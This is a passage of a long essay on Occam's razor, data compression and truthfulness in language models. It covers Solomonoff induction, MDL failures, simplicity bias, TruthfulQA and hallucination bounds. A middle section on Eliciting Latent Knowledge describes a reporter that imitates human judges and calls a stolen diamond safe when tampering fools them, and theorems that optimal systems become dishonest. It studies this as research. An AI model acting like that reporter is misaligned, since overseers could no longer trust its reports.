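Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, uses a parallel theorem to argue that the result cannot justify a preference for simplicity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out essential parts of the original definition, and that those parts rule out "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour the most complex hypotheses.

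Simple counting supports a weak version of their conclusion. In any language, only finitely many hypotheses are shorter than a given length, while infinitely many are longer. Since prior probabilities cannot add up to more than one, the total for all hypotheses longer than L bits must approach zero as L grows. A person can favour any finite number of long hypotheses, but not long hypotheses in general. This version of Occam's razor holds in every language, but it has little practical use because it doesn't specify the length at which the preference for shorter hypotheses must begin.

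Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a more useful version, in which simplicity is a property of a whole class of rules and is measured by the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "a bird can fly if it weighs less than w" have a VC dimension of 1. A single bird can be given either label by changing w, but with two birds of different weights, no value of w labels the heavier one as able to fly and the lighter one as unable to. Rules with both a lower and an upper weight limit have a VC dimension of 2.

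A class of rules with a lower dimension needs fewer examples before the rule that fits them best is probably close to the best in the class. This guarantee only compares the rule with others in the same class, so someone who considers only weight will soon find nearly the best weight rule, but that rule may still predict poorly which birds fly. Sterkenburg therefore recommends a simple class only as far as our prior knowledge allows, since a class that is too simple may contain no good rule.

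### The circle in Solomonoff's argument

Solomonoff's theory looks like a stronger justification because it comes with a proof that its predictions converge to the truth. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper sets out the argument that many readers draw from the theory: Solomonoff's predictors favour simple continuations of the data and are reliable whenever a computable process generates the data, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

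A theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013 exposes the flaw. Every predictor built from random programs, as Solomonoff's are, is a weighted average of all sources that a computer can approximate in a certain sense, and every such average with computable weights is a predictor of Solomonoff's kind. We can therefore replace "favours simplicity" in the argument with "assumes that the source is computable". The conclusion is then that predictors that assume a computable source are reliable if the source is computable, which we already knew.

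The guarantee also holds when shorter hypotheses don't get more weight, as long as every source gets some. If the true source has prior weight W, the predictor's total expected extra code length is at most −log₂ W bits. For example, if a prior gave half its weight to one very long program and that program were the source, the expected extra length would be at most one bit.

Sterkenburg saw more promise in treating computability as a limit on the methods people can design instead of a limit on the world. If all such methods are computable, a predictor that eventually does as well as any computable one would be the best we could hope for. In his 2026 chapter, *Solomonoff induction*, he is more pessimistic about this too. No program can even estimate the predictor's next-symbol probabilities in a way that is sure to improve at every step, so the predictor is hard to count among the methods people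 could use.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a related problem. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer the complaint about arbitrary languages by pointing out that the predictions converge in the long run. They answer the complaint about incomputability by recommending computable approximations. These answers conflict because different computable approximations do not always converge.

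### Prediction, efficiency and truth

Pedro Domingos distinguished two readings of the razor in 1999. He accepted that if two models will make equally many errors on new data, we should choose the simpler one because simplicity is useful in itself, for instance because people can understand the model. He rejected the claim that if two models make equally many errors on the training data, the simpler one will probably make fewer on new data. Part of his evidence came from Geoffrey Webb, who had added branches to decision trees without changing any of their answers on the training data. On average, the larger trees predicted new cases better.

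Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober had given a statistical defence of the second reading in 1994, using a result that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. A model with adjustable parameters can adapt to the noise in its data, which makes it look better than it is. Under certain conditions each parameter improves the apparent fit by about one unit on average, so Akaike subtracted the number of parameters k:

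score = ln P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k.

Suppose a straight line has two parameters and a log-probability of −50, while a cubic curve has four parameters and a log-probability of −49. Subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −52 for the line and −53 for the cubic, so the line is the better choice for prediction even though the cubic fits better.

Forster and Sober noticed a difficulty with this. Once we have found the best cubic, we can write down that exact curve as a separate model with no adjustable parameters. Its score of −49 beats both of the others. According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, we may weigh fit against simplicity only among models that we have some reason to consider apart from the current data. That seems right, but the reason then has to come from something other than the score.

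*The Material Theory of Induction*, by John Norton, goes further and denies that any universal principle of parsimony can count as evidence for an explanation. In Norton's view, appeals to simplicity are indirect appeals to facts about the subject. An astronomer who fits an ellipse to a new planet's positions, for instance, relies on what we know about gravity, which favours a curve that happens to have a short formula.

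A simple, false theory can also predict better than a complicated, true one. Kelly observes that when data are scarce, the true theory's many parameters may fit the noise so closely that its predictions are worse. We would then have good reason to use the simpler theory for forecasting but no reason to believe it.

Kelly compares the razor to a broken thermometer. A thermometer stuck at one temperature gives no information about the weather, and the razor always favors the simple theory, whatever the truth is. But fixed advice can still help. A small-town resident can send every lost driver to the highway without knowing where any of them live, because drivers who try the back roads usually have to turn round.

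To apply this to science, Kelly imagines a machine that emits a finite number of particles at unpredictable times, and we want to know the total. After two particles, someone who follows the razor answers "two". Suppose someone else answers "three". If no particle appears for long enough, he has to switch to "two" or risk being wrong forever. If a third particle then appears, he has to switch back to "three". He has changed his mind twice, while the person who followed the razor has changed hers only once. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves a general version, in which choosing the simplest theory that fits, and keeping it while it remains the simplest, is necessary and sufficient for this kind of efficiency. Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson later extended the result to competitors who use random strategies.

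Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that Kelly's argument gives no grounds for confidence in the theory that the razor recommends. After we have seen two particles, the true number may still be 50, and the theorem does not make "two" more probable. The notebook page *Occam's Razor* also describes the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in these theorems as less than compelling, but treats the problem as solvable. Even if Kelly is right, the benefit goes to an investigator who keeps collecting evidence and revising. A person who asks a chatbot one question and acts on the answer has no later chance to correct it.

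### When none of the available hypotheses is true

In statistics, a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the truth is called misspecified. Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved that the MDL rule can fail to find the best hypothesis in such a set, no matter how much data it has, in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2004, expanded in 2007).

In a simplified version of their construction, each example has a yes/no label and an endless list of yes/no features, and each rule predicts that the label equals one particular feature. In 55% of the examples, the easy ones, every feature matches the label. In the other 45%, feature 0 is wrong 22% of the time and all other features are coin tosses. Overall, feature 0 is wrong about 10% of the time, and every other feature is wrong 22.5% of the time.

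With 10,000 examples, feature 0 makes about 1,000 errors. Encoding the labels with this rule takes about 4,690 bits, or 0.469 bits per label. At least one of slightly more than 2^4,500 other features will almost certainly match all 4,500 hard labels by chance. Specifying that feature takes a little over 4,500 bits, and the labels then need no additional bits. MDL therefore chooses that feature, which will be wrong on about 22.5% of new examples. Doubling the data roughly doubles both totals, and MDL then chooses another feature that matches by chance.

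The Occam bound is still correct here. For a rule of about 4,500 bits and 10,000 examples, it allows an error rate of up to about 31%. The problem is the code's false assumption that feature 0's errors are equally likely in every example. They occur only in the hard ones. With a code that accounted for this, the labels would take about 3,440 bits and MDL would choose feature 0. But no hypothesis on the list accounted for it, so the shortest available description included the worse rule.

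Grünwald and Langford also proved that Bayesian prediction, which averages over the rules, can remain worse than the best single rule no matter how much data it gets. Their construction is artificial, but Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later found similar behaviour in ordinary regression when some data points were noisier than others. Their remedy was to give the data less weight relative to the prior. In the example above, halving the weight of the data would reduce the total for feature 0 to about 2,345 bits and leave the total for the lucky feature at just over 4,500.

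### Are real data simple in the right way?

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, are the most general form of the sceptical view. Suppose we have seen 1,000 birds and must guess whether the next one can fly. For every possible world in which it can, there is another with the same first 1,000 birds in which it can't. If all these worlds are equally probable, no method of using the first 1,000 birds to guess does better than a coin toss, so a preference for simplicity does no better than a preference for complexity.

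*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, disputes the assumption that all worlds are equally probable. If they were, compressible data would be extremely rare. Fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits, because there are too few short programs. Yet gzip reduces Wikipedia to about a third of its size. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks have a matching bias toward low complexity. In their experiments, networks designed for images could compress datasets from apparently unrelated fields, and language models tended to generate low-complexity sequences even before training.

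In 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson concluded from similar evidence that developers can let a network represent almost any function and give it a soft preference for simple solutions that fit the data, instead of restricting it to a few simple functions.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the no-free-lunch theorems make learning hopeless. But it relies on the observation that certain methods compress certain kinds of data, so it doesn't show that simplicity is a guide to truth in every language. Sterkenburg makes this complaint about Mingard and colleagues, who compared their networks' preference with Solomonoff's. He grants that it is interesting that the preference resembles a popular compression method and suits much real data, but says we still have to find out which data it works for and which it doesn't. Low overall complexity is also little help in predicting patternless facts,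 such as the last digits of a telephone number.

### Relying on the simplest feature

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong feature when several features fit. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues built datasets where several features could each predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needed to use it. In one dataset, a single straight cut separated the two classes along one input, while every other input needed several cuts.

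After training, the researchers scrambled one kind of feature at a time. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones left it perfect. The networks had not used the complex features at all, although these predicted the label equally well, and adding more of them made no difference. The pattern appeared in three common types of network. Another dataset joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of objects, with the digits as the simpler feature.

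These datasets were artificial because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined the effect and proved that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. When a straight cut separates the classes, such a network depends mainly on the direction of that cut, even if other features would make it more robust. They also found that networks trained on real photographs used only a small part of the information in their inputs. When they trained a second network on what the first had left unused and combined the two, the predictions became more resistant to noise.

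Other work suggests that a network can learn the better feature without using it much. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues studied networks that classified birds partly by the background, because most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared in front of water. The networks' internal representations still contained good information about the birds themselves. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, on a small set of photographs in which the background no longer predicted the type of bird, the networks became far more accurate on waterbirds photographed on land.

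## The objection that the simplest account of human text describes what people say

Critics of the compression argument say that even a perfect compressor of human text would learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes. The birds in Kirichenko's photographs were labeled correctly, but language models learn from text whose writers were often wrong, and nothing in the text marks the errors.

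Suppose that 60% of the texts about smashing a mirror say it brings seven years of bad luck and 40% mention only broken glass. A prediction with those percentages encodes each text's answer in 0.97 bits on average. A prediction that gives the true answer, only broken glass, a probability of 99% takes 3.99 bits on average, because most of the texts contradict it. Training that shortens the encoding therefore moves the model away from the truthful prediction, and a larger model will only match the 60% more closely.

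The objection depends on many people making the same mistake. If 40% of writers get a sum right and the other 60% are split evenly among 12 wrong answers, the right answer has the shortest code, even though most writers are wrong.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

Developers can also train a model further on questions whose answers they have checked. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this may not be enough. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to account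 for the tampering, so it must contain information about the tampering somewhere.

The developers then add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for human judges to be sure of the answer. Two different programs would answer all of these cases correctly. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and puts their values into words. A "human simulator" works out what a judge would conclude from watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for the judge to notice. In those cases, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

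Both programs encode the training answers equally well, so L(D | H) is the same for both and their two-part scores differ only in L(H), the length of the program. The simulator has to describe how a judge reasons, which takes the same number of bits for any predictor. The translator has to describe how each human concept corresponds to the predictor's variables. This description is short if the predictor represents rooms and diamonds roughly as people do, and long if it represents them as atoms or fields.

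For example, suppose the simulator takes 300,000 bits, while the translator takes 100,000 bits for a simple predictor and 10 million for one that models every atom. MDL then selects the translator for the simple predictor and the simulator for the atom-level one. A better model of the world can therefore make the honest translator longer than the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues give a more precise example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that move and collide. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules the objects seem to follow, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the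 objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter than the translator.

The simulator has two further advantages. First, a predictor that has to forecast people's behaviour already contains a model of people, which the reporter may be able to reuse with few extra bits. This is relevant to language models, since people wrote most of their training text. Second, the judges will make mistakes. The simulator can reproduce any mistake that follows from how judges reason, while the translator needs extra bits for each one. With a million yes/no training answers, an error rate of about 3% would add 200,000 bits, enough to cancel the translator's advantage in the example with the simple predictor. Christiano and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalizing an answer only when a judge considers it unambiguously worse than an alternative.

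### Penalties on length and computing time

Christiano and colleagues first consider favoring the translator by penalizing complexity, which amounts to preferring the more compressed reporter. As a refinement, they consider training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. A translator that answers only questions about diamonds needs just a few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of its model of the judge. Their counterexample is a very large predictor, where even a single concept, such as the number of people in a room, may correspond to a complicated function of the predictor's variables. They see no obvious limit to how complicated that function could become.

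Christiano and colleagues next consider penalizing computing time, which differs from preferring compression because a short program can take very long to run. The simulator has to work through the judge's whole picture of the scene to answer one question, whereas the translator may be able to look up something the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, that lookup could mean checking a great many of them, and the simulator may need little computation as long as the training questions don't require difficult reasoning. Harder questions won't necessarily help, since a question that depends on breaking a cipher would defeat both programs. They regard this counterexample as weaker than the one about complexity, and leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

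A variant also counts the time the predictor needs to compute whatever the reporter uses. The translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator would need the finished video. But a reporter could save time by stopping once it had established either that the diamond is safe or that the judge will think so. If a thief tampers with the camera before taking the diamond, this reporter stops at the judge's mistaken belief, before it reaches the theft, and wrongly answers that the diamond is safe.

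The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* cover a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator can satisfy this by using that state as a random seed to choose among stories a judge would find plausible. If the simulator was the shorter and faster program before, it remains so under this proposal.

These counterexamples show only that the proposed methods aren't guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of one way it would fail. They do not estimate how often real training would produce a simulator, and Christiano put the chance that a fully reliable method exists at perhaps 50%.

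### The 2026 impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world and the AI system's picture of it each as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An honest answer about a variable gives the value that is most probable in the system's own picture, even if that value is wrong. The developers can reward answers based only on what an evaluator can observe.

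One of their examples is a system that engineers train to judge whether computer code is correct. Every training label is right, but some code outside the training data has faults too subtle for the engineers to find. The questions "Is this code correct?" and "Would an engineer call this code correct?" have the same answers throughout training but different answers for code with those faults.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator and will therefore be dishonest. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

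The second theorem assumes that the training method has no preference among all the systems that perform optimally in training. It shows only that such a method cannot rule out a simulator, not that a simulator is likely. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a method that prefers shorter programs. Whether that preference would help depends on which program is shorter, as in the diamond example.

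The proofs also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. This removes the translation problem that made the honest program long in Christiano and colleagues' counterexample. Honest reporting can therefore fail for lack of evidence even when translation is easy.

### Popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA

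These arguments concern imaginary systems. For real language models, the best-known evidence comes from *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to elicit "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely in the training text. They contrast these with errors of poor learning, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the right answer is 152,643). A better fit to the training text would have helped with the multiplication, but it should make imitative falsehoods more common.

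The questions cover 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues started with questions that some people would answer wrongly and removed those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was acceptable.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model scored 17% below one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror. The second largest replied that it would shatter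 into a million pieces, and the largest that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, but they give good evidence that the questions didn't simply exploit some other weakness of that model. GPT-Neo/J, which played no part in the selection, showed the same trend. Larger models did better when one to three words in each question were changed to turn it into ordinary trivia. Rewording the original questions made little difference.

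A multiple-choice version comes even closer to a test of compression. Lin and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to each answer in a list of true and false ones, and scored the model by the true answers' share of the total. Since a more probable answer has a shorter code, this measures whether true answers get the shorter codes. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger models again did worse.

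That trend held in 2021 but has since reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined other tasks on which larger models had done worse, and found that performance often recovered in even larger models. Evans, Chua and Lin reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often scored highest.

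Better fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues had recommended over scale alone, is one likely reason for this trend. But the trend also appears in models trained only to predict text. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared public benchmark scores for 63 such models. Below roughly 3.5 billion weights, models that were better at reasoning tended to be less truthful, while above that size reasoning and truthfulness improved together. The threshold is uncertain and differs between model families, since GPT-3 was still getting less truthful at 175 billion weights. Even so, the result counts against the prediction that models that compress text better must repeat more popular errors.

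Current scores are hard to interpret. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports automatically graded accuracy between 59% and 67% for five models, including DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well behind the best models. Those figures can't be compared with the 58% that human graders gave GPT-3. Averages also hide large differences between subjects: DeepSeek-v3 scored 0.73 on false collective memories but 0.30 on misinformation.

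The multiple-choice version also had a serious flaw. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin responded with a version that offers only two answers, but *judging by the cover* (2026) reports that six surface features of the answers, including length and whether they open with a negation, are enough to score 68.9% on it without the questions. A high score may therefore partly reflect a preference for cautious or negative answers.

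### Truthful and untruthful personas

If a model has learned both the myth about mirrors and the correction, something must determine which one it produces. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models learn to group writers who tend to be right about many subjects and share features such as a formal style. They call such a group a truthful persona. They hypothesize that a model infers the kind of writer from the context and continues the text accordingly.

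Grouping writers in this way can shorten the description of what they say. If half of all writers are right about 90% of common myths and the other half about 10%, recording one writer's positions on 20 myths takes 20 bits without the grouping. With it, one bit identifies the kind of writer and the positions take about 9.4 more, for a total of about 10.4. The shorter description contains something close to a variable for truthfulness, but uses it to predict reliable and unreliable writers alike.

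Joshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Alpaca, a small chatbot. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations, before the model began answering a TruthfulQA question, whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier did better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy in which 100% is perfect) of about 65%.

The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% as scored by an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% as scored by humans. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%. The training questions contained no facts that would help answer the test questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, which suggests that the training mostly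 changed which answers the model gave from those it could already produce.

But the model may have learned something shallower. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the later results with hidden questions strengthen this worry. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a study of ten models, concludes that their representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

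A second experiment avoided these cues by using invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with the name of its imaginary author. In one dataset, each author was either reliable on every operator or unreliable on every operator. A small network trained on these data used an operator's true meaning when completing a reliable author's equation, even if that author had never used the operator before. In another dataset, each author was reliable on a different set of operators. The data still included the true meaning of every operator, but the network no longer extended an author's reliability to operators that author had not used.

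Joshi and colleagues could also read both answers from the network's activations. For equations by any of the four authors they tested, a classifier recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, compared with less than half the time for the answer to an unrelated operation. The network had computed both answers and output the one that fit the author. Because both meanings were equally easy to compute, the experiment doesn't show whether truth is simpler in real text. Controlled experiments on consistent falsehoods, described later, address that question directly.

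### Why predicting people may take a model of the world

Defenders of compression can reply that people write about a world they share, so the shortest way to predict what they write may be to model that world. A storm over a city leads to thousands of messages about wet shoes, late trains and fallen trees. Describing the storm once, along with how people react to storms, takes far fewer bits than describing each message. Even someone who thinks the earth is flat will report flight times and sunsets that fit a round one, so a model must represent both the earth's shape and the mistaken belief to predict everything that person writes.

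A 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt gives the reply some support. As Friedl and colleagues summarize it, any system that performs well under all changes to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. A language model can do well on ordinary text without meeting that condition, but the theorem makes it less plausible that a very capable predictor could rely only on a list of popular opinions.

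The reply is more convincing about what a model may contain than about what it will say, since Christiano and colleagues' predictor has an excellent model of the world and the human simulator still doesn't report it. Christiano's essay *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hopeful view that there may be a simple way to translate a system's model of the world into language, and that training on good answers will find it. Christiano reports that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this. The essay's reasons for doubt are again that the training answers may contain predictable errors and that a system that already predicts people can reuse that ability.

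The hopeful view has done fairly well on ordinary misconceptions. Plenty of people have written that breaking a mirror has no effect on luck, so a prompt or a little fine-tuning can direct a model to what careful writers say. This doesn't help when careful writers are also wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, and few suspected the bacterium that causes many of them. A model trained only on earlier text would probably give stress as the cause whether it was imitating a medical textbook or a worried patient. Joshi and colleagues accept this limit, because their hypothesis implies that a model's truthfulness cannot generalize to subjects on which nobody in the training data wrote the truth.

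## The case that compression itself produces confident falsehoods

Language models also make false statements that appear nowhere in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, and there is no popular myth about it for the model to repeat.

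The fourth view attributes many such errors to compression. On this view, the model has kept only the general pattern, here that a birthday is a day and a month, and fills in something plausible. Kalai and colleagues have a different explanation, covered later in this section.

### Where to put 8.5 bits

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next one, and each takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365) in any code. Compression can only change where those bits go. Storing a birthday in the model adds 8.5 bits to L(H), the length of the hypothesis, and removes 8.5 bits from L(D | H), the length of the data given the hypothesis, each time the text mentions the date. Storing it is therefore well worthwhile if the text mentions it 1,000 times, but saves nothing if the text mentions it once.

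A model with a fixed size limit may also have room for only part of a fact. For example, five bits of information about a birthday narrow 365 possible dates to about 11, which rules out most of the wrong dates but doesn't identify the right one.

### Guo and Li's theorem

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out the most efficient way to make errors of this kind. They imagine a huge collection of plausible claims, of which a small random selection are facts and the rest are false. During training, the model sees every fact, and no label is wrong. The trained model then scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Since no fact can be inferred from another, the model can recognize facts only by what it has stored. Its memory budget is the number of bits of information its weights hold about which claims are facts.

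Let P(s) be the share of facts that get the score s, and Q(s) the share of non-facts that get it. When facts are very rare among the claims, the smallest memory that will do is

bits per fact = the sum of P(s) × log₂(P(s) / Q(s)) over all scores s,

where P and Q are the distributions that make this sum as small as possible while keeping the errors within a chosen limit. Statisticians call the sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the facts' scores in a code designed for the non-facts' scores. If both groups get the same scores in the same proportions, the divergence is zero and the model needs no memory. The better the scores separate the two groups, the more memory they require.

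Suppose every fact gets the same high score, and a share q of the non-facts gets it too. The sum then has only one term, log₂(1/q). If the model has b bits per fact, log₂(1/q) equals b, and so

q = 2^(−b).

A counting argument shows why the model can't do better without rejecting some facts. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, and in each state the model accepts a share q of all claims. It accepts a random fact with probability q, so any one state makes it accept every fact on only about a share q^n of the possible lists of n facts. To have a suitable state for every list, the memory needs at least 1/q^n states, which takes n × log₂(1/q) bits, or log₂(1/q) per fact.

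The limit can also be reached. In a long numbered list of random tests that each accept a share q of all claims, about one test in 1/q^n accepts all n facts, and writing down its number takes about n × log₂(1/q) bits. That much memory is therefore enough, although finding the test would take impossibly long. Computer scientists already knew this trade-off from Bloom filters, compact data structures that record which items belong to a set and sometimes accept an item that doesn't. Guo and Li recover a 1978 result about such filters as a special case.

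One of Guo and Li's experiments used 10,000 facts among 10^13 candidates. At those sizes, a model with 10 bits for each fact would give one non-fact in 1,024 the same score as the facts, so it would accept nearly ten billion false claims. Each extra bit per fact halves the number of false claims, so 20 bits would leave about 9.5 million. An exact record of which candidates are facts would take about 31 bits per fact.

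Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory, only one solution is optimal under log-loss, the penalty that developers use in ordinary training. It gives every fact the same high score, gives that score to a share 2^(−b) of the non-facts as well, and gives all other non-facts a score of zero. Forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of all of them would be a worse use of the memory. A middling score for a non-fact would add to the loss, and it would save no memory unless some facts had that score too.

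Removing these false claims would barely lower the average loss that training minimizes. If the shared score is 0.99, a false claim that gets it adds 6.6 bits to the loss, but only one non-fact in 1,024 gets that score, so the average over all non-facts is about 0.0065 bits.

The harm from accepting non-facts depends on which claims people ask about. About one accepted claim in 1,000 is false if half of the questions concern facts and half concern randomly chosen non-facts, but only about one in a million is true if people draw claims at random from all 10^13 candidates. Guo and Li trained their models on equal numbers of facts and non-facts, so a very high score was appropriate for that mix. A model that has to produce an identifier is probably closer to the second case, because it must pick one from a vast number of candidates.

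### Why no threshold removes the false claims

In the optimal solution, accepting only claims that score above some threshold can't remove the false claims without also removing the facts, because both have exactly the same score. If that score is 0.99, a threshold of 0.95 accepts all of them and a threshold of 0.995 rejects all of them.

Developers can instead train a model to forget some of the facts and use its memory to recognize the others more reliably. Guo and Li derive the cost for any procedure that ends in a yes or a no. If the model rejects a share a of the facts and accepts a share q of the non-facts, it needs at least

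(1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) / q) + a × log₂(a / (1 − q))

bits per fact. With the same 10 bits per fact as before, the best possible results are:

| Facts rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 billion |
| 10% | 3.2 billion |
| 50% | 2.4 million |

Rejecting half the facts also removes more than 99.9% of the false claims, but the remaining 2.4 million false claims still outnumber the 5,000 recognized facts by almost 500 to one.

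The formula applies whether the model uses a threshold on its probabilities or a long chain of self-checks, as long as the final decision relies only on what the model has stored. With a fixed memory, a developer at this limit can reduce confabulation only by making the model reject more true claims. A model that accepts no false claims would need a memory that grows without limit as the number of candidate claims grows, unless it rejected everything. A Bloom filter can accept every fact with a fixed number of bits per fact, however many candidates there are, because it is allowed to accept some false ones. Guo and Li point out that no filter can do the reverse, forgetting some facts while never accepting a falsehood.

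### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the theory on small two-layer Transformers. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models had about 9,000, 15,000 or 33,000 weights. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. Guo and Li also varied how heavily errors on facts counted relative to errors on non-facts.

As the theory predicts, many non-facts scored in the same high range as the facts. The information in the scores, measured by the divergence, was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the models reached. Contrary to the theory, the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at one value when errors on facts had a low weight. Guo and Li attribute this to the network's design.

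The amount of memory was small. In a run where 0.3% of the candidate strings were facts, the divergence was 1.81 bits per fact, against a minimum of 1.61. At that minimum, about a third of all non-facts would get the same score as the facts. When the researchers weighted errors on facts four times as heavily as errors on non-facts, the minimum fell to 1.31 bits and the share of non-facts scoring the same as facts rose to about 40%. Pressing a model to recall every fact therefore made confabulation worse, and Guo and Li advise developers to put more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. The theory was less exact when facts were common. When 30% of the strings were facts, the divergence was 40% to 45% above the minimum.

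In a second experiment, Guo and Li used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion weights. They froze those weights and trained a small set of additional ones, a method called LoRA. The facts were 10,000 random 13-digit numbers in some runs and 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. They made convincing false ISBNs by keeping a real four-digit beginning, choosing the next eight digits at random and computing the correct check digit.

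Over twelve runs the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The results for ISBNs were no closer to the minimum than those for random numbers. Whatever the model already knew about how ISBNs work gave it no visible advantage, which makes sense because the false ISBNs followed the same rules as the real ones. Earlier training on text mainly helped the model learn faster. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.44 bits per fact. At that level, even an ideal scorer would give about 9% of the false ISBNs the same score as the facts.

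These experiments are good evidence that trained networks come close to the theoretical limit when their task is to tell facts from non-facts. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because none of the models had to write an answer and because ordinary training rarely includes random false claims labelled as false.

### Rare facts are lost first

In Guo and Li's theorem all facts are equally important, but real text mentions some facts millions of times and others hardly ever. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) studies which facts a model keeps. It starts from a function, introduced by Kolmogorov, that gives the shortest code for the data achievable with a model of at most a given length. A very short model can capture only what recurs in nearly every sentence, such as grammar. As the length limit rises, the model can add common facts, and then rarer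 ones.

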